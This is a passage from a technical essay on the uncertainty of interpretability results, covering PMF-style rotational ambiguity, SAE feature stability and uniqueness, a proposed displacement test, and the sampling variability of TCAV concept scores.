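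Each pure sample in the example has a zero amount of one profile, and these zeros stop the two profiles from moving towards each other. The profiles can still move apart to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which fit all five samples exactly with non-negative amounts. PMF could exclude this solution only if the true profiles contained zeros. Even a full set of such zeros would not strictly prove uniqueness, because two elementary steps may be possible together when neither is possible alone.

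Many of an SAE's feature strengths are zero, which should make it hard to blend features that often fire separately. Zeros in its decoder vectors don't prevent blending because those vectors may contain negative numbers, so sparsity has to prevent it instead. For example, after blending (1, 0) and (0, 1), each pure sample needs two active features instead of one. This comparison is an inference from the equations.

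Sparsity gives no such protection to a feature that fires only when another one does, as a "Labrador" feature might fire only alongside a "dog" feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, discuss the identity

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i),$$

where $a_i$ and $z_i$ are the direction and strength of the general feature, and $a_j$ and $z_j$ are those of the specific one. It has the same form as an elementary rotation. For any $\lambda \geq 0$, the fit is unchanged and both features fire on exactly the same inputs as before. A penalty on total strength does break the tie, but it can do so badly. If the two directions are at right angles, the penalty is lower for a slightly negative $\lambda$, which moves part of the general feature into the specific one. This is absorption.

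Suppose feature 4,512, the invented suspicion feature, fires only on tokens where an "exam question" feature also fires. The activations then don't determine how much of the exam direction belongs in feature 4,512. Its 3% firing rate would be the same whatever amount was included, but the effect of removing its direction from the model might depend on that amount.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

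Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which only one sparse dictionary can fit. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, considered data built from a dictionary $A$ of $m$ vectors, with at most $k$ of them in each sample. They require the spark condition:

$$A z_1 = A z_2 \;\Rightarrow\; z_1 = z_2 \quad \text{for all } z_1, z_2 \text{ with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries.}$$

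This means that no two sparse combinations give the same data, or equivalently that any $2k$ of the vectors are linearly independent. Given enough varied samples, any dictionary of $m$ vectors that reproduces the data exactly with $k$ or fewer at a time must then match $A$, apart from the order and scale of its vectors. In one version of the theorem, $k+1$ random samples for every possible set of $k$ vectors are enough. The theorem requires $k$ to be smaller than $m$, so it doesn't cover the air example, where mixed samples use both of the available profiles.

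Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the result to noisy data. If the misfit is small enough, the error in the recovered vectors is at most proportional to it. They also showed that the data need not contain every combination of features, as long as the combinations containing any given feature share no other feature. Some of the original vectors are recoverable even when the fitted dictionary is somewhat too large.

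Their sufficient number of samples is

$$N = m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m.$$

For an SAE with 16,384 features, 64 of them active, this comes to about $2^{620}$ tokens. The longest training run in the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues used 10 billion, or about $2^{33}$. A smaller sample might still determine the dictionary, since the formula gives a sufficient number of tokens rather than the minimum, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Checking the spark condition is also impractical, because verifying it for a particular dictionary is NP-hard and no known method is fast enough at this size. Almost every randomly chosen dictionary satisfies the condition when activations have at least $2k$ dimensions, and GPT-2's 768 are far more than the 128 required. But a language model's dictionary is not random, so it may not satisfy the condition.

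Work from 2025 and 2026 deals with SAEs more directly. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves uniqueness without assuming a known number of features, but it requires each data point to contain only a few features and the features to be nearly orthogonal. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full and unique recovery in the limit where almost every input contains a single feature, which is far from the case for an SAE that uses 64 features per token.

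Peng and colleagues proved that a sparse dictionary is unusually rigid if it describes the data exactly and every combination of $K$ features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. No other dictionary can then describe the data with fewer active features per input, and any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many. They also proved that an SAE too small to hold every feature can still recover the most common ones. Feature $i$, which is active on a share $p_i$ of inputs, is recoverable if

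$$p_i \geq C\sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant and the sum covers every feature rarer than the $m$ most common.

They tested this idea on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their features, while principal components fitted to the same data sets typically shared about 1%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

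The guarantee is weak for the rare features that auditors often care about. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-2}$, the number of features the guarantee covers grows with the square root of the dictionary size. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, that square root is only 128, although the constant in the bound could change the count. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than their bound guarantees, so a rare feature that the theorem doesn't cover may still be correct.

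The table lists the main conditions in these theorems and ways that activations might violate them. Not every theorem needs every condition, and the right-hand column is partly inference.

| Condition | How activations may break it |
|---|---|
| The dictionary reproduces the data almost exactly | The main TopK SAEs for GPT-2 leave about 11% of the variance unexplained |
| Small sets of features are linearly independent | Many features may lie in the same plane or another small subspace |
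| Each feature sometimes occurs without any given other | A specific feature may fire only alongside a general one |
| No input contains more than $k$ features | The number of features may vary from token to token |
| Each feature is a single direction | Some concepts seem to follow curves |

A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable strengths either. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that with some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, the paired decoder vectors of two seeds had an average similarity of 0.81, but only about 40% of the features active on a token in either SAE were active in both. The 3% firing rate of feature 4,512 could therefore change on retraining even if its direction hardly moved.

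### Subspaces that return when single features do not

The unstable features in the GPT-2 SAEs cover much the same region of activation space from one seed to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions this region has. They put the decoder vectors in a matrix and calculated its singular values $\sigma_i$, which show how much the vectors spread out along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank is

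$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The effective rank is 100 if the vectors spread equally over 100 axes, and lower if a few of those axes dominate. Larger sets of vectors tend to have higher ranks, so the comparison used sets of equal size. The effective rank was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable features and 80% to 81% for stable ones.

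They then took the main axes of the unstable features in one SAE and measured how much of the unstable features in another SAE lay along them:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\lVert P^{(a)}X^{(s)}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{(s)}\rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $X^{(s)}$ contains the unstable decoder vectors from seed $s$, and $P^{(a)}$ projects them onto the main axes from seed $a$. The axes from one seed approximated the subspaces from the other seeds well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from one SAE's decoder vectors worked about as well on an SAE from another seed as on the one it was trained on.

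The shared region is large, though. An effective rank of 0.65 corresponds to about 500 dimensions, and a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of any set of vectors. An auditor who learned only that feature 4,512 lies in this region would know very little about its direction.

The simulation with features confined to a plane is a much cleaner case. The SAEs recovered the plane better than chance but did not reliably recover the features inside it. The uniqueness theorems help explain why. Each sample contained eight features, so their spark condition requires any 16 features to be linearly independent, but any three vectors in a plane are dependent.

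Gerasimov and colleagues could still recover some of the features in the plane. They selected samples on which exactly one unstable feature was active, added the SAE's residual to that feature's vector, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the SAE's own vectors were. This worked only because they knew how many features to look for, and they present it as a diagnostic. But it suggests that the SAEs failed to use information in the data that distinguished the features. If so, the disagreement between seeds came partly from poor fitting rather than from a tie between equally good solutions.

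### Concepts with several valid bases

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that activations in Llama 3.1 8B follow smooth curves or surfaces for concepts such as age, temperature, colour and the days of the week. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre for "Wednesday" to the centre for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly.

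For example, a model might represent hue as a circle in a plane. An SAE could cover the circle with three decoder vectors 120 degrees apart, using at most two at a time. If every hue were equally common, rotating all three vectors by 60 degrees would not change the fit or sparsity. Yet each new vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its nearest old one, below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. An auditor comparing the two SAEs would conclude that none of the three features had reappeared, although both SAEs had captured the whole circle.

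Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this kind of freedom explains the instability that others had reported. A small, fixed group of features can span the subspace that contains such a concept, or many features can each cover a small part of it. In simulations, the number of active features determined which of these an SAE learned. In real models, Bhalla and colleagues found a fragmented mixture of the two. They also propose finding the groups by fitting a model of which features tend to fire together and which tend to exclude one another.

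Penalties on strength can encourage this fragmentation. Suppose two features at right angles span a plane. An input of length 1 halfway between them needs a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, while a new feature pointing straight at it needs a strength of only 1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves for an idealized concept that adding such a feature lowers the penalized loss even when the existing features can already reconstruct every input exactly. The proof covers the penalty on total strength and does not extend to TopK SAEs.

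They also proved a geometric bound that holds for any sparsity rule. If a concept occupies $d$ dimensions and an SAE can use only $k<d$ features for it at a time, the number of features needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-(d-k)/k}$. For a three-dimensional concept with one active feature, halving the error takes about four times as many features. Their alternative SAE, which learns whole subspaces instead of single directions, showed less absorption on GPT-2 but reconstructed activations less accurately.

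If feature 4,512 covers one part of a continuous scale of suspicion, its direction may be arbitrary while the group of features that covers the whole scale is not. An auditor could then report how reproducible the group's subspace is and how much of the activation lies in it, and avoid claims about the feature's own direction.

### A displacement test for one SAE feature

Displacement could show which of these situations applies to a given feature. The test proposed below has no known published trial on an SAE.

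PMF analysts displace one number in a profile. A single entry of a decoder vector has no clear meaning, and the vector's length is fixed at one, so it makes more sense to tilt the whole vector. Let $w$ be the decoder vector of the audited feature and $v$ a unit vector at right angles to it. The tilted vector is

$$w(\theta) = \cos\theta\,w + \sin\theta\,v.$$

The auditor would:

1. Set the feature's decoder vector to $w(\theta)$ and hold it there.
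2. Retrain the rest of the SAE, including all the encoder weights, from its current state and with L0 unchanged.
3. Record the reconstruction loss on new text.
4. Repeat this for larger angles until the loss passes a preset limit.

In the air example, an analyst with only the three mixed samples could tilt the profile (4, 1) by 20 degrees, as far as (3, 2), without increasing the misfit. With the pure sample included, any tilt toward (3, 2) would increase the misfit. At (3, 2), the best fit to that sample leaves a squared error of 1.92 out of 17.

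Activations have 768 or more dimensions, too many to test every tilt, so the auditor has to choose a few. One useful choice is to tilt a feature towards the closest feature in an SAE trained from another seed. If the loss stays flat the whole way, the two features are interchangeable. If the loss rises and then returns to its starting level, they are separate solutions, and the directions between them fit worse. If the loss ends up lower, the original SAE was not at its best solution. The auditor can also tilt towards a feature that would change the finding, such as "exam question" for feature 4,512. A few random tilts would provide a baseline.

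### Choosing the limit

PMF's usual limits assume known measurement uncertainties, which activations don't have. The total loss is also a poor guide, because an auditor could tilt a rare feature by 90 degrees without a visible rise. A better measure compares the rise with what the feature contributes:

$$\rho(\theta) = \frac{L(\theta) - L(0)}{L_{\text{removed}} - L(0)}.$$

The auditor measures all three losses on the same held-out tokens, those on which the original feature fires. $L(0)$ is the loss of a control SAE trained for the same number of extra tokens without a tilt, and $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the control's loss when the feature's strength is set to zero. The control is necessary because extra training alone may lower the loss.

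If only the feature's own strength could adjust, and the residual had no component along $v$, $\rho$ would equal $\sin^2\theta$, which is 7% at 15 degrees, 25% at 30 and 50% at 45. If the measured curve is close to this, the activations determine the direction well. If it is far below, other features are compensating for the tilt. PMF analysts make a similar comparison when they check how fast an interval widens as they raise the limit.

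The limit is still a matter of judgement, as it was for Paatero and colleagues in 2002. They considered a rotation certainly acceptable if it introduced $k$ near-zero values and raised Q by less than $k$ units, and in practice they rejected rises of tens of percent. They had no reliable rule for rises between those extremes. An auditor could report the angle at several limits, such as 5%, 10% and 20%. A 10% limit allows a tilt of 18 degrees even if nothing compensates, so only a clearly larger angle suggests ambiguity. For example, feature 4,512 might reach the limit at 20 degrees in random directions but at 55 degrees towards "exam question". The auditor could then say that the activations do not clearly separate suspicion from the presence of an exam.

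### Swaps, encoders and cost

The test can easily give a misleading result when a dictionary has thousands of features. When the auditor tilts feature 4,512, a rarely used feature may move into its old direction. The loss would return to normal and the direction would look free to change, even though the SAE had only rebuilt the same feature under another number. This resembles a factor swap in PMF. The auditor can detect it by comparing every retrained decoder vector with the original $w$, or prevent it by keeping all of them at least $\theta$ degrees away from $w$. With that constraint, the test measures how well the SAE can fit with no feature in that region.

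The encoder can also cause the opposite error: the loss may rise because the encoder fails to find good strengths for an adequate dictionary. Nelson and colleagues saw this in artificial data, where a standard sparse-coding algorithm recovered much more consistent strengths than some of the SAEs' own encoders did from the same dictionaries. An auditor could therefore also compute the loss with such an algorithm. If the loss rises only with the SAE's encoder, the tilt is not the cause.

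Testing a whole dictionary is impractical, because displacing every element of a 768 by 16,384 dictionary would take about 126 million fits at PMF's rate of about 10 fits per element. Testing one feature would take only 21 retraining runs, covering four tilts at five angles each plus a control. If each run used 2 million tokens, the amount Gerasimov and colleagues used to tune their pooled dictionaries, the total would be about 4% of the billion tokens they used to train one SAE.

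Such short runs may stop before the other features have fully adjusted. The loss would then look too high and the interval would be too narrow, so the auditor should extend a few runs to see whether the angle grows. Rare features also need specially chosen text, because a feature that fires once in a million tokens would appear about twice in a run of this length. The auditor could add text on which it fires and give those tokens less weight to keep the overall mixture the same.

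### Constraints that narrow the choice

Outside knowledge can remove some of the ambiguity. In an analysis of Hong Kong air, sulphate appeared in almost every factor, which seemed implausible. Researchers pulled it towards zero in several factors, and Paatero and colleagues report that the factors became more plausible without a significant rise in Q. Few people have comparable knowledge of what a language model's features should look like, so constraints on SAEs tend to be more general.

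Archetypal SAEs require every decoder vector to be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Archetypal SAE* after finding that ordinary TopK SAEs for DINOv2, an image model, had an average similarity of only about 0.5 between seeds. Archetypal SAEs were about as stable as older dictionary-learning methods, and a relaxed version that lets vectors deviate slightly from the averages matched the reconstruction of ordinary SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text activations.

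The air example shows how such a constraint can make a wrong answer stable. Every weighted average of (5, 5), (9, 6) and (6, 9) has an iron-to-sulphur ratio between 2:3 and 3:2. The true profiles lie outside this range, so the constraint excludes them. The only pair of allowed directions that fits all three samples is (3, 2) and (2, 3), so a method that fitted the data exactly would return this false pair from every seed. If the data included a pure sample from each plant, the same constraint would lead to the true profiles. Archetypal SAEs are a good choice if, for each feature of interest, some activations contain almost only that feature, but this is hard to verify in a language model.

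Other constraints act on the weights or the strengths. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that a small penalty on squared weights increased the share of features common to three seeds on Pythia-70M. The penalty also roughly doubled the success rate of steering, in which researchers amplify a feature to change the model's output. Because steering is an independent check, the two results together are better evidence than a rise in stability alone.

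SAE design can matter as much as an added penalty. In the GPT-2 experiments, a JumpReLU SAE and a TopK SAE each explained 90.2% of the variance, but 3.8% of features were unstable in the JumpReLU SAE, compared with 11.8% in the TopK SAE. The JumpReLU SAE used more features per token (93 versus 80).

Nelson and colleagues changed several parts of the SAE in turn and found that better reconstruction did not make the features more reproducible on real activations. Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap in active features between seeds on Pythia-160M from 40% to 63%, with slightly worse reconstruction. Adding a penalty that keeps co-occurring features distinct lowered the overlap to 53%. Adding a more powerful encoder as well gave the best reconstruction but an overlap of only 38%, even though the same combination had been almost perfectly stable on their simpler artificial data.

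Paatero and colleagues warned in 2002 that a constrained solution has less room to rotate because the analyst has fixed part of it, so this reduced freedom does not prove that the solution is better. They also pointed out that analysts cannot use the same outside knowledge both to guide a solution and to check it. An auditor who trains an SAE with a stabilizing constraint should therefore lift the constraint during the displacement test. Otherwise the interval may be narrow because of the constraint rather than the activations.

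## Putting intervals on concept-based explanations

An auditor who already knows which concept to look for can collect examples of it and calculate the direction that separates them from other inputs, without training a dictionary and searching through it. A second family of methods finds concepts that weren't named in advance by factorizing activations into a small number of parts. Researchers have studied the sampling error of the first family in detail. The second has almost the same mathematics as PMF, so PMF's methods should carry over to it more easily than to SAEs.

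### From examples to a score

The direction that separates the examples is a concept activation vector (CAV). Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018, together with a score called TCAV (testing with CAVs) that measures whether a concept influences a model's output. The usual illustration is whether "stripes" makes an image classifier more likely to answer "zebra". The calculation has five steps:

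1. Collect examples of stripes, and $N$ random images from the training data.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The CAV, $v$, is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the stripes.
4. For each zebra image $x$, calculate the gradient of the zebra output with respect to the activations, $\nabla g$, and multiply it by the CAV to get the sensitivity, $S(x) = \nabla g \cdot v$.
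5. Report the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity.

A positive sensitivity means that a small step along the CAV would raise the zebra output. A TCAV score near 1 therefore means that stripes push the model towards "zebra" for almost every image, and a score near 0.5 means that they have no consistent effect. In a language model, an auditor could use prompts that look like tests as examples of the concept, and the score of a refusal's first word as the output.

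A simpler version of step 3, called difference of means, subtracts the average activation of the random examples from the average activation of the concept examples.

### Why the vector settles and the score may not

Different random examples give different CAVs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved for several kinds of classifier that the sum of the variances of the CAV's entries falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, if the concept examples stay the same. Their experiments covered images, tables, text and image–text models, with 10 to 300 random examples and 50 CAVs at each setting.

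How quickly the variance fell as examples were added depended on how they calculated the CAV. A variance proportional to $1/N$ would fall thirtyfold between 10 and 300 examples. For one layer of the image model ResNet-50, their fitted curves imply a 21-fold fall for difference of means, 7-fold for logistic regression and only 1.6-fold for a linear support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code. They recommend difference of means, which is also much faster to compute.

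In most of their settings, by contrast, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as $N$ grew, or fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero.

As an invented example, suppose activations have two dimensions and the CAV approaches (1, 0) as random examples are added. Six of ten zebra images have the gradient (1, 0), so their sensitivity is always 1. The other four have the gradient (0, 1), so their sensitivity equals the second entry of the CAV, whose true value is zero.

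| Random examples | CAV in run A | Score in run A | CAV in run B | Score in run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | (1, 0.05) | 1.0 | (1, −0.05) | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | (1, 0.005) | 1.0 | (1, −0.005) | 0.6 |

The larger sample makes the error in the CAV ten times smaller, but the score still jumps between 0.6 and 1.0. The four votes also flip together, because they all depend on the same CAV. The standard interval for a proportion is based on independent votes, so it would not account for this dependence.

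The sign of a small but nonzero sensitivity does settle eventually. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{N}$, an image with a true sensitivity of 0.01 needs about 10,000 random examples before its sign is right 98% of the time. In practice, the size of the plateau varies. In Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted curves, the standard deviation of the score levels off at about 0.04 for one ResNet-50 layer, but 0.15 for a layer of a BERT-based text classifier. At 0.15, one run could easily give a score of 0.5 and the next 0.7.

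The gradient can also be unstable. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) warns that this instability can reverse the sign of a concept's effect. It tests for such reversals by averaging the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the image.

### Replacing the hard vote

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces each yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1. An image with a strongly positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1, while one with a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half.

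They assume that, for a given image, the measured sensitivity follows a normal distribution around its true value, with a standard error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem supports this assumption for large samples. The standard error $\tau_i$ differs between images, so each image needs its own. The score for $m$ images is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right),$$

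where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. A very large $\kappa$ gives back the ordinary TCAV score. With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive, provided that every true value was equally plausible beforehand.

With difference of means, $\tau_i$ is easy to calculate. The auditor multiplies every example's activations by the image's gradient, which turns each example into one number. Then

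$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{s_c^2}{n_c} + \frac{s_r^2}{n_r},$$

where $s_c^2$ and $s_r^2$ are the variances of these numbers among the $n_c$ concept examples and the $n_r$ random examples. This follows from Schnoor and colleagues' formula for the covariance of the CAV. It is the ordinary standard error of a difference between two averages.

In the zebra example, suppose the standard error is 0.05 with 100 random examples. The four doubtful images count as 0.84 each in run A and 0.16 each in run B, so the scores become 0.94 and 0.66 instead of 1.0 and 0.6. More random examples do not narrow this gap, because the measured sensitivity and its standard error shrink together. For an image with a true sensitivity of zero, the calibrated vote is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

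The probabilities also depend on treating every value of the true sensitivity as equally plausible. If most true sensitivities are near zero, the probabilities are overconfident. For example, if true sensitivities are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation equal to the standard error, and a measured value is two standard errors above zero, the chance that the true sensitivity is positive is 92%, but the formula gives 98%.

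### Many small runs or one large run

Kim and colleagues recommended dividing the random examples into groups, calculating a CAV and a score from each, and averaging the scores. Wenkmann and Garreau support this for TCAV scores because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. They advise using one large sample only if the CAV itself is the result, such as for steering a model.

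Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller groups give noisier CAVs, so more votes fall on the wrong side of zero and the average score moves towards 0.5. The table uses their formulas to compare the methods for a fixed total number of examples. The true sensitivity is zero for the neutral image and two full-sample standard errors above zero for the positive image.

| Method | Neutral image: standard deviation of the vote | Positive image: average vote |
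|---|---|---|
| One large run, hard vote | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Ten small runs, averaged | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| α-TCAV set to match ten runs | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| α-TCAV set to give probabilities | 0.29 | 0.92 |

Wenkmann and Garreau found that averaging makes the results for neutral images much more stable, but it also understates the evidence for the positive image. Schnoor and colleagues can reproduce the average of $s$ small runs from one large run by setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$. They proved that the result has the same expected value and no more variance, if the normal model holds and the covariance of the CAV is known. For neutral images the variance is about a third lower. An auditor who can estimate the covariance well therefore has little reason to split the sample. This value of $\kappa$ suits an auditor who needs a stable ranking of concepts, but $\kappa=1$ is the better choice for estimating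 a probability, although its results vary more between reruns.

Neither setting measures how strong an effect is. A tiny positive sensitivity can have a probability near 1 if the sample is large enough.

### What more random examples leave unchanged

Concept examples are usually much scarcer than random ones. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples. If the variances in the formula for $\tau_i$ are both 1, then 50 concept examples and 50 random ones give a standard error of 0.20. Raising the number of random examples to 1,000 lowers it to 0.145, and even an unlimited number would lower it only to 0.141. Wenkmann and Garreau's variance can fall to zero because they treat the concept examples as fixed. In separate tests, they also varied the number of concept examples and found that larger sets generally gave more stable CAVs.

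A safety test based on few examples can be inconclusive. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along a concept direction in 14 language models. Each direction came from 16 pairs of prompts. A model passed if the two groups were more than 3.5 standard deviations apart, and fell into the most serious category if they were less than 2.0 apart. Messenger resampled the pairs 1,000 times and found that the 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4 standard deviations, more than twice the gap between the two thresholds. Messenger considers the lower end of the interval a more honest summary than the point estimate.

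Adding more concept and random prompts can't correct a CAV that points at the wrong concept. Suppose an auditor wants a direction for suspicion of being tested, but 90% of the concept prompts are multiple-choice questions, compared with 10% of the random prompts. If the two concepts contribute additively to the activations, the difference of means contains 80% of the multiple-choice direction as well as the suspicion direction. Sampling more prompts from the same sources only makes the estimate of this mixture more precise. The auditor could instead compute the difference of means separately for multiple-choice prompts and for other prompts, then average the two differences.

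Schnoor and colleagues saw the effect of such a mixture in tests on bird photographs. They calculated CAVs for ten attributes from 40, 160 or 400 examples, with 250 redraws at each setting. They then compared the votes with signs from a much more precise reference CAV. One reference pooled all the birds, so it could partly reflect which species had the attribute. Another compared birds within each species and averaged the differences.

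The probability setting did best against the pooled reference. Its probabilities were less accurate against the balanced reference, where the setting that imitates small runs was generally more robust. The error of some smoothed scores grew slightly with more examples, because less noise masked the systematic difference between the two directions. The probabilities are therefore calibrated for the direction the examples define, which may not be the concept the auditor has in mind.

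The random examples also help define that direction. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out that the choice of non-concept examples is rather arbitrary and can strongly affect the CAV, which also makes that choice a target for manipulation. An auditor who compares test prompts with web pages is asking a different question from one who compares them with ordinary user requests.

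Wenkmann and Garreau also review earlier evidence on choices that stay fixed during resampling. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different data sets. Nicolson and colleagues found that a concept's direction changes from layer to layer and overlaps with the directions of related concepts. An auditor can repeat the analysis with examples from other sources, at other layers and with related concepts held constant. The auditor should report the differences between these results beside the sampling interval, because averaging them into it would hide which choice the finding depends on.

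### Bayesian estimates of concept importance

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried to account for some of these problems in the estimate itself, in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*. They considered two reasons for doubt: the data used for the explanation may not contain the concept, or the concept may be hard to recognise from the model's activations.

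The method uses CLIP, a separate model that places images and text in the same space, so the auditor can name concepts without collecting examples. Let $\theta$ be the angle between an image and the concept's name in CLIP's space. Let $\delta$ be an angle that measures how poorly the audited model's activations can reproduce CLIP's scores for the concept. The method assumes that the true strength of the concept in that image lies between $\cos(\theta+\delta)$ and $\cos(\theta-\delta)$. If $\theta$ is 60 degrees, the range is 0.34 to 0.64 when $\delta$ is 10 degrees and −0.17 to 0.94 when $\delta$ is 40 degrees.

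A Bayesian linear regression then predicts the model's output from the concept strengths. It gives each concept's importance a mean and a variance, and pulls noisy concepts towards zero. In a simplified case, the estimated importance is

$$\frac{u_k\cdot w}{u_k\cdot u_k + \lambda\sigma_k^2},$$

where $w$ is the direction that determines the output, $u_k$ is the concept's average direction, $\sigma_k^2$ is the noise in that direction and $\lambda$ controls how strongly noise counts against the concept. Piratla and colleagues also tried estimating the noise by repeating the fit on random samples, but found this a poor measure of uncertainty.

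They tested their Bayesian method by explaining one scene classifier with two image collections. On a scale from 0 to 1, importance scores based on rank differed between the collections by an average of 0.19 for their method, and by 0.41 for both TCAV and a comparison method that used human labels for every concept. Accurate labels did not reduce the shift, so noisy concept recognition can't explain all of it. The Bayesian scores were closer than TCAV's to the human-label scores on both collections, so their stability doesn't seem to come only from pulling all the estimates towards zero. These comparisons ranked concepts by mean divided by standard deviation, so they don't show how often the intervals contain the true importance.

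Later work separated the model's lack of knowledge from ambiguity in the input. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) trained five small predictors for each concept on top of a frozen language model. The lowest and highest of the five probabilities form the interval, and a separate output predicts how much human annotators would disagree. On restaurant reviews, using the small language model DistilBERT, that output had a correlation of 0.74 with the annotators' uncertainty, partly because they trained it on annotator disagreement. The disagreement between predictors had a correlation of only 0.25 with errors.

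The interval has no stated coverage. If a sixth predictor came from the same process as the other five, it would fall outside their range a third of the time. The method also requires a model that makes its predictions through named concepts, so an auditor can't apply it directly to an ordinary language model.

### Finding concepts by factorization

Methods that extract concepts automatically start from a matrix $A$ of activations, with one row for each image or part of an image. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several of them solve versions of the same problem:

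$$\min_{U,V}\ \lVert A - UV^{\top}\rVert_F^2.$$

Each column of $V$ is a concept's direction, and each row of $U$ lists the amount of each concept in one image. ACE, an early method, clusters image segments, so each segment contains exactly one concept. Two later methods, ICE and CRAFT, use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which allows several concepts per image but no negative numbers in $U$ or $V$. This is the PMF model with images in place of air samples, activations in place of chemical species, and concepts in place of sources. Unlike PMF, NMF gives every squared error the same weight.

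Fel and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the PMF bootstrap. They extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, matched them one to one and compared their directions. On a scale where lower is more stable, NMF scored 0.14 to 0.17 across three image models, principal component analysis 0.38 to 0.43, and clustering 0.04 to 0.08. Clustering was the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. The test gives one average for each method, so it doesn't give an interval for any one concept.

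Plain NMF requires non-negative activations. Many image-model layers satisfy this because they set negative values to zero, but activations in language models usually have both signs. Researchers therefore use semi-NMF, which keeps the amounts non-negative but lets the directions contain negative numbers. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies it to language-model activations. Barez and colleagues report that semi-NMF has been competitive with SAEs in small evaluations, but that there have been few systematic large-scale comparisons.

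Allowing negative numbers in concept directions makes rotational ambiguity much worse. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an input contains 2 units of the first and 3 of the second, so its activations are (2, 3). If the second direction changes to (−1, 1), 5 units of the first and 3 of the second still give (2, 3). The same change works for every input because the amount of the first concept only rises. It also works with (−10, 1), or however negative the first entry is, so displacement would give no lower limit for that entry. NMF rules out this change because it doesn't allow negative entries.

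Semi-NMF therefore needs another constraint before displacement can give useful intervals. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) adds a penalty on the total of the amounts. With both directions scaled to length one, the change to (−1, 1) raises this total from 5 to 9.2, so the penalty would discourage it. The argument about displacement and the procedures below are inferences from the equations.

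### Running the PMF methods on concepts

The bootstrap needs almost no change for NMF on an image model. The auditor should resample whole images, because parts of the same image resemble each other. Each interval should be reported with the share of resamples in which the concept appears.

Displacement needs a meaningful number to displace. As with SAEs, single entries of a direction are unsuitable, and 20 concepts with 2,048 activations each have 40,960 of them. At the layer just before the output, however, a class's score is a weighted sum of the activations. If $w$ contains those weights and the average amount of each concept is fixed at one, then

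$$c_k = v_k\cdot w$$

is concept $k$'s average contribution to the score. An auditor could fix $c_k$ at a higher or lower value, refit everything else and measure the rise in misfit. At PMF's rate of 10 fits per displaced number, 20 concepts would take 200 fits. The combined method with 50 resamples would take about 10,000. Neither method has a known published trial on a network's activations.

The main obstacle is the lack of measurement uncertainties. An auditor could instead use the typical size of each activation's residual, so that activations with large values don't dominate the fit. But the misfit $Q$ would then be close to the number of entries by construction, so it could no longer show whether the model fits.

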